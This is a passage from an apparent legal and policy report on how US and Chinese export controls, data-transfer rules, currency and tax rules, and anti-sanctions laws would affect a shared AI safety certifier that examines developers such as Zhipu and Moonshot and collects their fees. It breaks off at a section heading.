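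An AI certifier has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. It could withhold the questions and still point to a published standard if it published the requirements and the method. Its claim to have a published standard would be much weaker if the real pass mark appeared only in a confidential annex. The certifier may charge for the standard, or limit it to paying members as long as any interested member of the public can join, which rules out a club of invited developers.

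Advice on fixes probably qualifies when it explains how to meet a requirement of the standard, because implementing a standard is part of the definition. General help with making the model more capable does not. A certifier that also sold consulting would need to keep that work separate from certification.

The removal of the weights entry may have widened the exemption. Advanced closed weights could not have met the first condition while the Control List restricted them on other grounds. If they are now EAR99, the text seems to allow an American developer to release them for a conformity assessment, even to a team that includes a listed company's employee. The Bureau probably did not intend this when it wrote about "low-level" technology, and a developer would be unwise to rely on this reading without written advice.

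The 2024 rule was interim, with public comments due by 16 September 2024. The chip rule of November 2026 amends the same part of the regulations, but its summary mentions no change to the standards exemption. The Bureau could narrow the exemption with another rule, so a certifier should check the current text before each contract.

### How IEEE went further than the law

Shortly after the Huawei listing, IEEE, a US-based association of engineers that publishes journals and standards, told its editors not to let Huawei employees review or edit papers. IEEE feared that showing them unpublished papers could count as releasing technology to a listed company. Huawei employees could still join IEEE, submit papers and attend its conferences.

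A Peking University professor quickly resigned from IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended some of its cooperation with IEEE. In early June, within days of the restriction becoming public, IEEE lifted it after receiving clarification from the Commerce Department. IEEE said it had wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk.

The restriction damaged IEEE's claim to be an international body, and the law had not required it. A shared AI certifier could make the same mistake. For instance, its lawyers might remove Zhipu's employees from every committee when the law only limited what the committees could show them. Getting the Bureau's advice before any Chinese company joined would be safer than announcing a ban and reversing it.

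### Running a Chinese model on advanced chips

A certifier that tests a model on its own computers needs powerful chips, usually American ones. Until 19 November 2026, American export rules did not generally stop a data centre abroad from renting Chinese companies remote access to such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since that date, changed this for large amounts of computing power.

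Under the rule, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power "to or for" certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The requirement can also apply later, if a data centre abroad begins supplying such companies after it has received the chips, in which case its owner or operator must obtain the licence. A certifier that only rents computing time does not transfer any chips, so it would not normally be the applicant.

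The computing power would also usually be too small to reach the threshold, which is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit. 日本時事新聞 calculated that this equals 2,500 chips at the minimum speed in one of the rule's main definitions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 760 of them.

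Testing needs far fewer chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte of memory. Sixteen H100s can hold it, and together they reach about 2 percent of the threshold, so a certifier could run more than forty copies at once without exceeding it.

A very large test programme would raise the question of whether the certifier was using the chips "for" the Chinese developer. According to 日本時事新聞, the rule covers a non-Chinese customer's work if the data centre knows that the customer is training a model for a Chinese company, taking part in such training or providing the company with a model. Independent testing is not on that list. But the developer would be paying for the work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. Some safety tests also briefly retrain a model to find out what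 it can do without its safeguards. If the certifier gave the retrained model to the developer, it would be harder to call the work independent testing.

The certifier's choice of data centre matters more than these details. If a centre in Malaysia already supplies Chinese companies with nearly 12 million units, its operator might refuse even a small extra job. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A data centre in the United States avoids the problem because using chips there involves no export or foreign transfer.

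The rule would also affect a certifier that wanted its own chips. Shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files a report. An international certifier based in Singapore would therefore need a licence for its test cluster, even if it never examined a Chinese model. A certifier with headquarters in Hong Kong or Macau would itself count as a restricted company.

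The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A group planning a certifier could ask the Bureau to state that independent safety testing does not count as computing "for" the developer. The group would have a reasonable argument, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop remote computing arrangements from getting around existing restrictions.

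### Personal data in the test material

A certifier's files may also contain personal data, which a Justice Department rule protects separately from export controls. The rule took effect in April 2025, and further duties on audits and record-keeping followed in October. It restricts access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans by China, several other countries, and people or companies linked to them. The threshold is 10,000 people for health or financial records, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as face scans, and 100,000 for certain combinations of ordinary identifiers. The rule applies even if names have been removed.

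Most safety tests use invented prompts, so they would fall far below these thresholds. A review of real incidents could reach them if OpenAI gave the certifier a year of conversations in which American users discussed their health. An American certifier would then have to meet federal security requirements to let an employee living in China work on those files. Selling or licensing the files to a Chinese company would be unlawful.

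The model itself can be a source of data. In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot can reproduce health records from its training data, and an American company that knowingly licenses it to Chinese users may be supplying them with those records. An American developer should therefore tell the certifier whether its model leaks training data before a Chinese examiner starts testing it.

### One examination from start to finish

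Suppose a team of American citizens in California examines Zhipu against a published safety standard, starting with one of the company's open-weight GLM models. The team exports nothing at this stage, because it only downloads the weights from a public website, rents chips in an American data centre and runs its own tests.

If the team then publishes its full report, Zhipu can read it and the team needs no licence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models in 2025. Sharing a private draft is riskier. If the team sends Zhipu unpublished explanations of each failure so that Zhipu can correct mistakes, the team may be exporting technology to a company on the US Entity List, which would require the standards exemption or a licence.

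Zhipu next asks the team to examine an unreleased model. Online access seems simplest, but it would send the team's prompts to Zhipu's servers. Ordinary questions are unlikely to count as technology, but a cybersecurity test that uploads unpublished attack code could, because it gives Zhipu the code. The code might also be on the Control List for reasons the standards exemption doesn't cover. Zhipu could save the test questions and train on them too.

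Sending the weights to California would let the team test the model without giving Zhipu the tests, if Zhipu were willing and Chinese law allowed it. The team could receive the weights without an American licence and delete them afterwards. Zhipu's engineers could explain how to run the model, but the team would have to be careful about what it told them.

The report is the hardest part. Zhipu will probably not want the team to publish details of an unreleased model, so the team has to send it the findings privately. Under the broader reading of the standards exemption, the team could explain why the model failed a requirement and how to meet it, provided the material was within the permitted categories. Under the narrower reading, the team would need a licence for anything that counted as technology, and Commerce would probably refuse one for Zhipu. The team should ask the Bureau which reading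 applies before signing the contract.

If the Bureau chose the narrower option, the team could still tell Zhipu whether the model had passed and which clauses of the published standard it had failed, but Zhipu's engineers would have to work out the repairs themselves. Moonshot is not known to be on the Entity List, so the team could normally send it the full report without a licence if everything in the report was EAR99.

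## Checking the payment and the exchange under Chinese law

Chinese law restricts the examination much more than the fee. A developer such as Moonshot can pay a foreign company for a genuine service without ministry approval, as long as its tax office and bank receive the right documents. Sending an unreleased model or users' conversations abroad is harder and may need official approval. China also penalises some compliance with foreign sanctions, so a certifier risks a penalty if it turns away a Chinese developer because of an American sanctions list.

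### Sending the fee abroad

Chinese currency rules separate current-account payments, mainly for goods and services, from capital-account payments, such as investments and loans. Under the State Council's *Regulations on Foreign Exchange System of the People's Republic of China* (2008), the government does not restrict current-account payments. The developer can use foreign currency it already holds or buy some from a bank, but the transaction must be genuine and the bank must check the documents. In its *现行有效外汇管理主要法规目录* (2026), the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) still listed these regulations and the tax-filing rules described below as in force on 30 June 2026.

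An examination fee should count as payment for a service. If Chinese developers instead bought founding shares in the certifier, they would be investing abroad, and would have to register the investment and obtain any approvals it needed before sending money out of China.

The State Taxation Administration and SAFE's *国家税务总局、国家外汇管理局关于服务贸易等项目对外支付税务备案有关问题的公告* (2013) requires the developer to make a tax filing for any single service payment worth more than $50,000. Splitting a $5 million fee into a hundred exempt payments of exactly $50,000 would look like evasion to any bank that read the contract. Calling the fee a voluntary contribution would not avoid the filing, because donations to foreign organisations need it too.

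For a $5 million fee, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives its tax office the completed form and a stamped copy of the contract, with a Chinese translation if the contract is in another language.
2. The tax office issues a serial number and a verification code. It does not have to review the tax position on the spot, and in Shenzhen the filing is free and immediate, according to the Shenzhen Tax Service's *Tax record filing for outbound payments for trade in services* (2024).
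3. The bank verifies the filing online. It also checks that the parties, the amount and the nature of the payment match the contract, as SAFE's *服务贸易外汇管理政策问答* (2021) requires.
4. The bank sends the money, with the letters "SWBA" and the last six digits of the filing number in the payment remarks.

If the developer pays in instalments, it files only before the first one. Ding and Zhou, in *Tax Filing for Outbound Payments in China*, trace this to a 2021 rule change. Three years later, the Shenzhen page still listed filing before every payment as a requirement, so the local office's expectations are worth checking.

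Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay before the examination begins. Chinese rules allow this if the bank is satisfied that the advance payment is genuine, lawful and reasonable. A payment into their proposed reserve for retesting would be harder to justify because the developer might have no scheduled work to show the bank. Payments in yuan follow separate rules.

In practice, whether a payment goes through depends largely on the bank. SAFE's *服务贸易外汇业务政策问答（三）* (2021) tells banks to confirm that a purchase of currency for a future service payment is "necessary" as well as genuine, which leaves them room for judgement. A bank that fails to check documents can be fined 200,000 to 1 million yuan (roughly $30,000 to $140,000) and, in serious cases, lose the right to conduct the business concerned. A developer that moves money abroad by fraud can be fined up to 30 percent of the amount,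 or more if the case is serious.

Established companies may have an easier time. China Trade News (2026) reported that by the end of June 2026, 33 banks had joined a reform that simplifies transactions for customers they rate highly, and had given 53,000 companies that rating. Xinhua's *China to expand institutional opening-up of forex in H2* (2026) reported that SAFE also planned to improve settlement for trade in services in the second half of the year. A developer should ask its bank about both measures before agreeing to a payment date.

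### Tax on a $5 million fee

If Moonshot hired a certifier in Geneva for $5 million, it would have to withhold Chinese value-added tax (VAT) even if the examiners never entered China, because it would be using the service there. DLA Piper's *Key Changes in the New Implementation Regulations of the China Value-Added Tax* (2026) gives a nearly identical example involving a foreign consulting firm. The rate for "modern services", a category that has included certification, is 6 percent.

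Whether China taxes the certifier's fee depends on what the fee pays for. Under the State Council's *Implementing Regulations of the Enterprise Income Tax Law* (2024), income from a service arises where the supplier performs it, so China does not tax income from an examination carried out in Geneva. Royalties arise where the payer is located, so if part of a Chinese firm's fee is for the right to display the certifier's mark, China can tax that part. The rate is 10 percent, according to PwC's *The People’s Republic of China Tax Facts and Figures 2026* (2026), unless a tax treaty sets a lower one.

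| Contract | Moonshot's total cost | VAT | Income tax | Certifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination only, VAT added to the price | $5,300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| Examination only, VAT included in the price | $5,000,000 | $283,019 | $0 | $4,716,981 |
| $4.5 million for the examination and $500,000 for the mark, VAT added | $5,300,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 | $4,950,000 |

The contract should say who bears the VAT. If it doesn't, the certifier loses about $283,000, as the second row shows, while Moonshot can usually deduct the VAT it pays on business purchases from the VAT it owes on its sales.

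The tax calculation changes if the certifier works inside China. A place where a foreign organisation provides services can count as its establishment there, and China taxes an establishment's profits at 25 percent. If the certifier made a profit of $1 million on the contract, all of it attributable to the Chinese establishment, it would owe $250,000. Tax treaties often limit this tax. The treaty between the United States and China generally exempts a service project that lasts no more than six months in any twelve-month period.

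### Is a certifier a law-enforcement body?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law defines data as any record of information, so the ban covers model weights and test logs as well as personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. Under the Data Security Law, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and closed if the consequences are serious.

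Neither law defines a judicial or law-enforcement body. A private association that examines developers under contract, and whose strongest penalty is withholding a certificate, does not fit the ordinary meaning of the term. A government agency that can fine developers or ban their products probably does. A private certifier that must report failures to an American regulator is harder to classify, because Chinese officials could see it as collecting evidence for that regulator.

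Few penalties under Article 36 have become public, so there is little evidence of how broadly officials would apply it. China's long refusal to let American inspectors see audit files suggests that they could apply it broadly. A certifier could reduce the risk by keeping Chinese developers' files in China and promising to warn the developer before giving anything to a government, but it could not promise to disobey a court in its own country. Before relying on the private-body argument, the developer should ask the Chinese authorities whether they accept it.

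### Reviews of data leaving the country

A data transfer to a certifier can require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China even if the certifier is clearly private. The assessment is compulsory for "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Under rules issued in March 2024, companies need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have notified them or published a description that covers it.

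For personal information, the 2024 rules count the people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules. For other companies, the requirements are:

- **Fewer than 100,000 people, with no sensitive information:** the company needs neither an assessment nor a standard contract.
- **From 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or fewer than 10,000 if the information is sensitive:** the company must file a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a special certification for data transfers.
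- **At least 1 million people, or 10,000 if the information is sensitive:** the company must pass the security assessment.

Suppose the certifier wants to study 12,000 conversations, each with a different user discussing their health. Health information is sensitive, so the developer would need an assessment. Deleting the names would not remove this requirement if someone could still identify the users from what they wrote. The developer could instead send 2,000 conversations under a standard contract, or let its own staff search the full set and report totals to the certifier.

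China's cyberspace regulator treats remote access from abroad as an export of data, so the rules apply even to files kept on a Chinese server if examiners in Geneva can open them. American export rules are looser on this point. An examiner who only submits test prompts to a chatbot, and does not open its developer's records, should rarely receive other people's data.

An assessment takes up to 45 working days once the regulator accepts the application, and longer in complicated cases. Approval normally lasts three years. In April 2025 the regulator reported that it had completed 298 assessments by the end of March. Of the 44 that involved important data, seven failed. A developer with important data therefore has a reasonable chance of approval, but it is unclear from these figures how the regulator would treat a request to send a frontier model to a foreign examiner.

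### State secrets

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Officials must follow a legal procedure to classify information, so a developer's commercial secret is not automatically a state secret. A developer is most likely to hold state secrets if it works for the army, the police or a ministry, because its training data, customer list or incident records could then contain classified material.

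Chinese criminal law forbids supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to any foreign organisation, so the ban applies even if the certifier is private. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence. In 2023 Chinese security agencies raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connected paying clients with industry experts. State television accused it of helping foreign clients obtain secrets and reported that one expert had received a six-year sentence.

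A certifier also pays for access to knowledgeable people, and it would ask about subjects at least as sensitive as those Capvision's clients raised. It would be safer to exclude government work from the examination and have the developer's secrecy officer clear each document. The certificate should then state that it does not cover government work.

### Technology that needs an export licence

China controls technology exports under two overlapping systems. Under the Foreign Trade Law, a catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A revised version of the law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a Shenzhen government trade centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心). The separate Export Control Law of 2020 covers military goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

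Since August 2020 the catalogue has restricted some AI technologies, including speech recognition, personalised recommendations and "interactive understanding", a term vague enough to describe part of what a chatbot does. The government added these entries while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, and lawyers widely interpreted the recommendation entry as a way to give Beijing a say in the deal. A developer should therefore check the catalogue again shortly before sending anything, even if its lawyers cleared the plan when it signed the contract.

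Chinese developers have published the weights of many models, which suggests that Beijing does not usually treat weights alone as restricted technology. The certifier can download a published model like anyone else, so examining one avoids most of the problem. Sharing an unreleased model with the certifier is less clearly permitted. An engineer's explanation of how the developer trained it looks even more like a technology export, and the rules can cover technical services as well as sales.

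If the catalogue restricts the technology, the developer must apply to the commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign party. The authorities have 30 working days to decide whether to allow the negotiations, and another 15 to decide on the licence after the parties sign a contract. A certifier that discusses the examination in detail before asking whether the technology is restricted may already have begun negotiations that needed approval.

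The Export Control Law can apply even when nothing crosses the border. It covers a Chinese company supplying a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual, so briefing a Swiss examiner in Beijing could require a licence. General-purpose chatbots are unlikely to be controlled themselves, but material about military uses or advanced cyberattacks could be. Unlicensed exports can bring fines of five to ten times the value of the business done, and Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) warns of criminal liability for smuggling or illegal business operations.

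### China's rules against foreign sanctions

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets the government retaliate against people and organisations involved in foreign measures that it considers discriminatory. Article 12 also forbids anyone from carrying out such measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. The injured party can sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and recover its losses.

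In March 2025 the State Council issued detailed rules for implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. They allow the authorities to freeze intellectual property as well as cash and securities, and to ban cooperation in technology and other fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Council adopted Regulations on Implementation of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*. A certifier with no money in China might still have a certification mark registered there, which the authorities could freeze.

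China issued two more decrees in April 2026, and both matter to a certifier, although Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few entirely new legal ideas in them. It describes them as an organised and selectively expanded version of tools China had developed since 2020.

Under Decree 834, which concerns supply chains, foreign organisations that take discriminatory measures against Chinese companies and cause substantial harm can face an investigation, trade restrictions and visa bans, as Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains. Refusing to certify a Chinese developer could fit this description if foreign customers would not buy its models without the certificate.

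Decree 835 deals with foreign laws that reach too far beyond their own borders. Once the government identifies a foreign measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, officials can put a foreign organisation that promotes or takes part in the measure on a "Malicious Entity List", then forbid companies in China to deal with it or give it data. Such a ban would end a certifier's work with Chinese developers.

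The restrictions can also extend to any organisation that a listed party helped to form or helps to run, with no ownership threshold like the one in America's 50 percent rule. If Beijing listed an American developer that had co-founded the certifier, it could restrict the certifier too. The founders could lower this risk by giving up their seats once the certifier was running, but they would still have helped to form it.

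Enforcement has been narrower than these texts allow. *From Legislation to Action* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that until 2025 the authorities used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law mainly in disputes over subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet. Decree 835 also lets officials take the milder step of calling a company in for an interview and ordering it to correct its conduct.

### A case where both countries' orders apply

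In one example of the conflict, the United States put five Chinese oil refiners on its blocking list for allegedly taking part in the Iranian oil trade. On 2 May 2026, China's Commerce Ministry ordered Chinese citizens and organisations not to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. This was the ministry's first order under the blocking rules it issued in January 2021, as CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* notes.

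Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), one of the refiners, might ask an American certifier with a Shanghai subsidiary to inspect its safety systems for $5 million. If the American company took the money, Treasury could fine it up to $10 million, twice the value of the transaction. If the Shanghai subsidiary refused because of the sanctions, it would break the Chinese order, since a company incorporated in China is a Chinese organisation even if its owner is American. Hengli could then sue the subsidiary for damages.

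The 2021 rules let a Chinese company ask the ministry for an exemption from such an order, so the subsidiary could apply, but it would have to tell the ministry which American rule it wanted to obey. It could also ask Treasury for a licence to serve Hengli, though either application could be refused.

A certifier in Geneva would have more freedom if it used no American staff, banks or technology, though it would still risk being sanctioned by the United States. China's 2021 rules address this kind of situation because they target foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from dealing with companies in third countries, according to Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*.

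The conflict is milder for AI developers at present. The Chinese order names only the five refiners, and none of the eight developers discussed earlier is known to be on the American blocking list. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but American law still allows an American certifier to take it as a customer, and refusing it altogether would create a legal risk in China. The certifier would do better to accept Zhipu and withhold only the items it could not get a licence for.

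Even that partial refusal could lead to a lawsuit in China. The contract should list what the certifier will deliver, and make anything that needs a licence conditional on getting one. A general promise to "comply with all US sanctions" would be easier for Zhipu's lawyers to attack than a clause about a particular piece of software.

### How companies have behaved

Companies that comply with sanctions seldom announce it, so there is little public evidence. The best-known example comes from Hong Kong, whose leader, Carrie Lam, was sanctioned by the United States in August 2020. That November, she said she had no bank account and kept piles of cash at home because the government was paying her salary in banknotes. China's largest state banks operate in Hong Kong, but they need access to dollars. This happened before China passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which Beijing has not extended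 to Hong Kong, so mainland banks might now behave differently.

A foreign company sued in China made the opposite choice. Hughes Hubbard's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law Gets Teeth* (2025) notes the law's first use in a legal proceeding. A Chinese marine engineering company sued a foreign customer in the Nanjing Maritime Court for withholding payment because of American sanctions, and the customer settled and paid.

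PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, tried to stay in both markets. American law bans nearly all imports containing cotton from Xinjiang. In September 2024 China's Commerce Ministry began investigating PVH for allegedly boycotting that cotton, and in February 2025 it put the company on its Unreliable Entity List, an older blacklist for foreign companies. PVH said it followed the law wherever it operated, and it kept selling clothes in China. The listing came on the day new American tariffs took effect, which suggests that relations between the two governments influenced its timing.

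A certifier may have more to fear from the kind of ban China imposed on TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes apart chips, including those in Huawei's phones, and publishes what it finds. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry put the company on the same list and forbade organisations in China to give it information, accusing it of helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies, among other things. TechInsights could still buy a phone in a shop and take it apart, but a certifier can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

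## How either government could stop, order or devalue the payment

Even if the fee breaks no existing rule, either government can forbid it or press its own developers to pay or withhold it. Either can also refuse to accept the certificate, which leaves the payment lawful but gives the developer little reason to make it. The US government has broader written powers to forbid payments, while the Chinese government has more ways to direct companies without publishing anything.

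### Stopping the payment

#### What American emergency powers allow

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit transactions involving any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The act separately covers payments through banks that involve a foreign interest.

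These powers would cover a payment from OpenAI to a certifier in Geneva, because a foreign party would have an interest in the money. They would not normally cover a payment to an American certifier, unless it had foreign owners or passed part of the fee to a foreign partner. The act does not require the President to show that the certifier broke any law.

A new threat requires a new declaration of emergency, which would give the certifier some notice. But dozens of declared emergencies remain in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago, and a president could argue that one of them already covers the certifier. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

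In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act does authorise. A president can therefore still use the act to ban payment of a certification fee, but not to tax it.

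Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts look for clear wording before accepting that Congress delegated a highly consequential power. A certifier could make the same argument against a ban, but it would probably fail because the act expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions.

The tariff case also shows how long a successful challenge can take. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but put those rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A certifier might run out of money during a similar wait, even if it eventually won.

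#### How the International Criminal Court became hard to pay

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 Trump signed an order imposing sanctions, first on the court's prosecutor, over its pursuit of Israeli leaders. By August 2026 the administration had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*. It had also used the order to sanction outside organisations, including the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designation Updates*, 2025).

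On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the International Criminal Court itself on its blocking list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to operate, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Treasury issued four general licences the same day. One allows the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days. Judging by the titles listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), the others cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and detainees. A sanctioned body that depends on American software therefore needs Treasury's permission for that software as well as for its bank transfers.

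The United States pays no dues to the International Criminal Court, so the main financial danger comes through the court's Dutch bank, ABN Amro. The bank has a large American business settling share trades, and that division made a net profit of €298 million in 2025. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* that Washington could use this exposure to fine the bank, prosecute it or, at worst, sanction it too. It is unclear how real the risk is. Cedric Ryngaert, a Dutch law professor, said the uncertainty itself has a "chilling effect" because companies cannot tell whether the sanctions cover them.

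US sanctions on the International Criminal Court take full effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide services to the court, according to van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. A member state such as Germany could then approve its contribution but find no commercial bank willing to receive it.

The European Union's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, much as China's rules do. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the European Commission to activate it for the court before the 180-day licence expires. ABN Amro might then have to break either European or American rules. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) also proposes giving the court access to the European Central Bank and other public banks, which would make it less dependent on a commercial bank's willingness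 to take risks.

An AI certifier would be far less provocative than the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and claims jurisdiction over some Americans. But the court's treaty and 125 members did not keep it off the US sanctions list. Blocking a shared certifier would also do damage sooner than blocking the court, because American developers would be among the certifier's main customers and would have to stop paying it unless Treasury licensed them to continue.

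#### Threatening other states over the shipping charge

Washington can also obstruct a payment by pressing third countries. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, agreed on a plan to charge large ships for emissions above certain limits. Owners would pay $100 or $380 per excess tonne, depending on how far they missed the target. Companies from many countries would therefore pay into a single international fund under the IMO's rules.

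Days before the vote to adopt the plan that October, Rubio and two other cabinet secretaries threatened the states that supported it. They said the US might bar those countries' ships from its ports, charge extra port fees, restrict visas for crews and sanction officials. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. China, which had supported the plan in April, voted for the delay.

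The plan survived that setback for a while. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that it emerged from another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite American pressure to weaken it. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) called the dispute a test of whether multilateralism could defy the United States.

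Opponents made further gains in the first week of December, when delegates approved a text that weakened the earlier measures but put off adopting any version, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes that most countries backed the core design and that talks will continue in 2027. A charge cannot now begin before 2029, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

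The United States has no veto at the IMO, so it needed other governments to vote for delay. A certifier that developers paid by contract would not need a vote by governments. It would still need a host country, and its certificates would be worth more if other countries recognised them. Switzerland or Singapore might hesitate to host the certifier or recognise its certificates if Washington threatened their exports.

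#### Slowing a payment at a Chinese bank

China's laws against foreign sanctions allow it to ban dealings with a certifier, as it did with TechInsights. It can also slow the payment through the banks. In late 2016, when large sums were leaving the country, Reuters reported that the foreign exchange regulator, SAFE, had begun vetting transfers abroad of $5 million or more, down from an earlier threshold of $50 million.

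The tightening targeted investments, but European companies complained that it also delayed ordinary dividends. Banks have enough discretion over service payments, such as a certification fee, that a few calls from the regulator could delay a $5 million payment for months without a formal ban.

### Ordering or discouraging the payment

#### Directing Chinese developers

Foreign critics of Chinese companies often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Many Western officials believe this lets the state force any company to help with intelligence work. Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that the law does not oblige equipment makers to install back doors. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect companies' lawful rights. The dispute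 is hard to settle because any requests for help would be secret.

The law would be an unusual way to make Moonshot pay a certifier or to stop it from paying. It matters mainly because an intelligence agency could use it to ask a Chinese developer's employees for confidential test questions, or for whatever they had heard about American models on a shared committee. The employees could not lawfully tell the certifier about the request.

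The Communist Party has a more routine presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires companies to support that organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. The party's influence in private companies is less formal and varies, so the existence of a committee at a developer is weak evidence of whether it would intervene over a fee.

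State shareholdings can give officials a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A stake that small would not matter under America's 50 percent rule, but the director could learn of a planned payment early and object to it.

Informal guidance is probably the most practical way for Beijing to discourage a fee. In July 2025, after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing another Nvidia chip and cancel their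 orders.

Beijing had published no law against buying either chip. But the same regulator reviews chatbots before their public release and decides whether companies may send certain data abroad. A developer waiting for one of those approvals would be unlikely to pay a certifier the regulator disliked. The regulator could also encourage payment if Beijing thought a certificate would help Chinese models sell abroad.

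#### Pressure on American developers

The US government can use its purchases as leverage. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which put its business with defence contractors in doubt. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

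The dispute was not about certification, but an American developer with federal contracts would have to consider whether paying a certifier that the White House opposed could provoke a similar reaction.

The US government could also try to impose conditions through export licences. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxing exports, a prohibition the Supreme Court restated in the tariff case. The agreement went ahead anyway, since a company that wants a licence has little reason to sue over its terms. If an American developer needed a licence to share controlled technology with the certifier, the Commerce Department could try to attach conditions about who else the certifier worked for.

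Officials can also ask firms to stop without ordering them to. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. The agency reportedly wanted any further work done by a small team working with the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

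This suggests that American developers can treat a request as negotiable. But it is weak evidence about a certification fee, because the companies had commercial and scientific reasons to continue the research, whereas a developer might welcome an excuse to skip an expensive examination.

#### Where the legal checks differ

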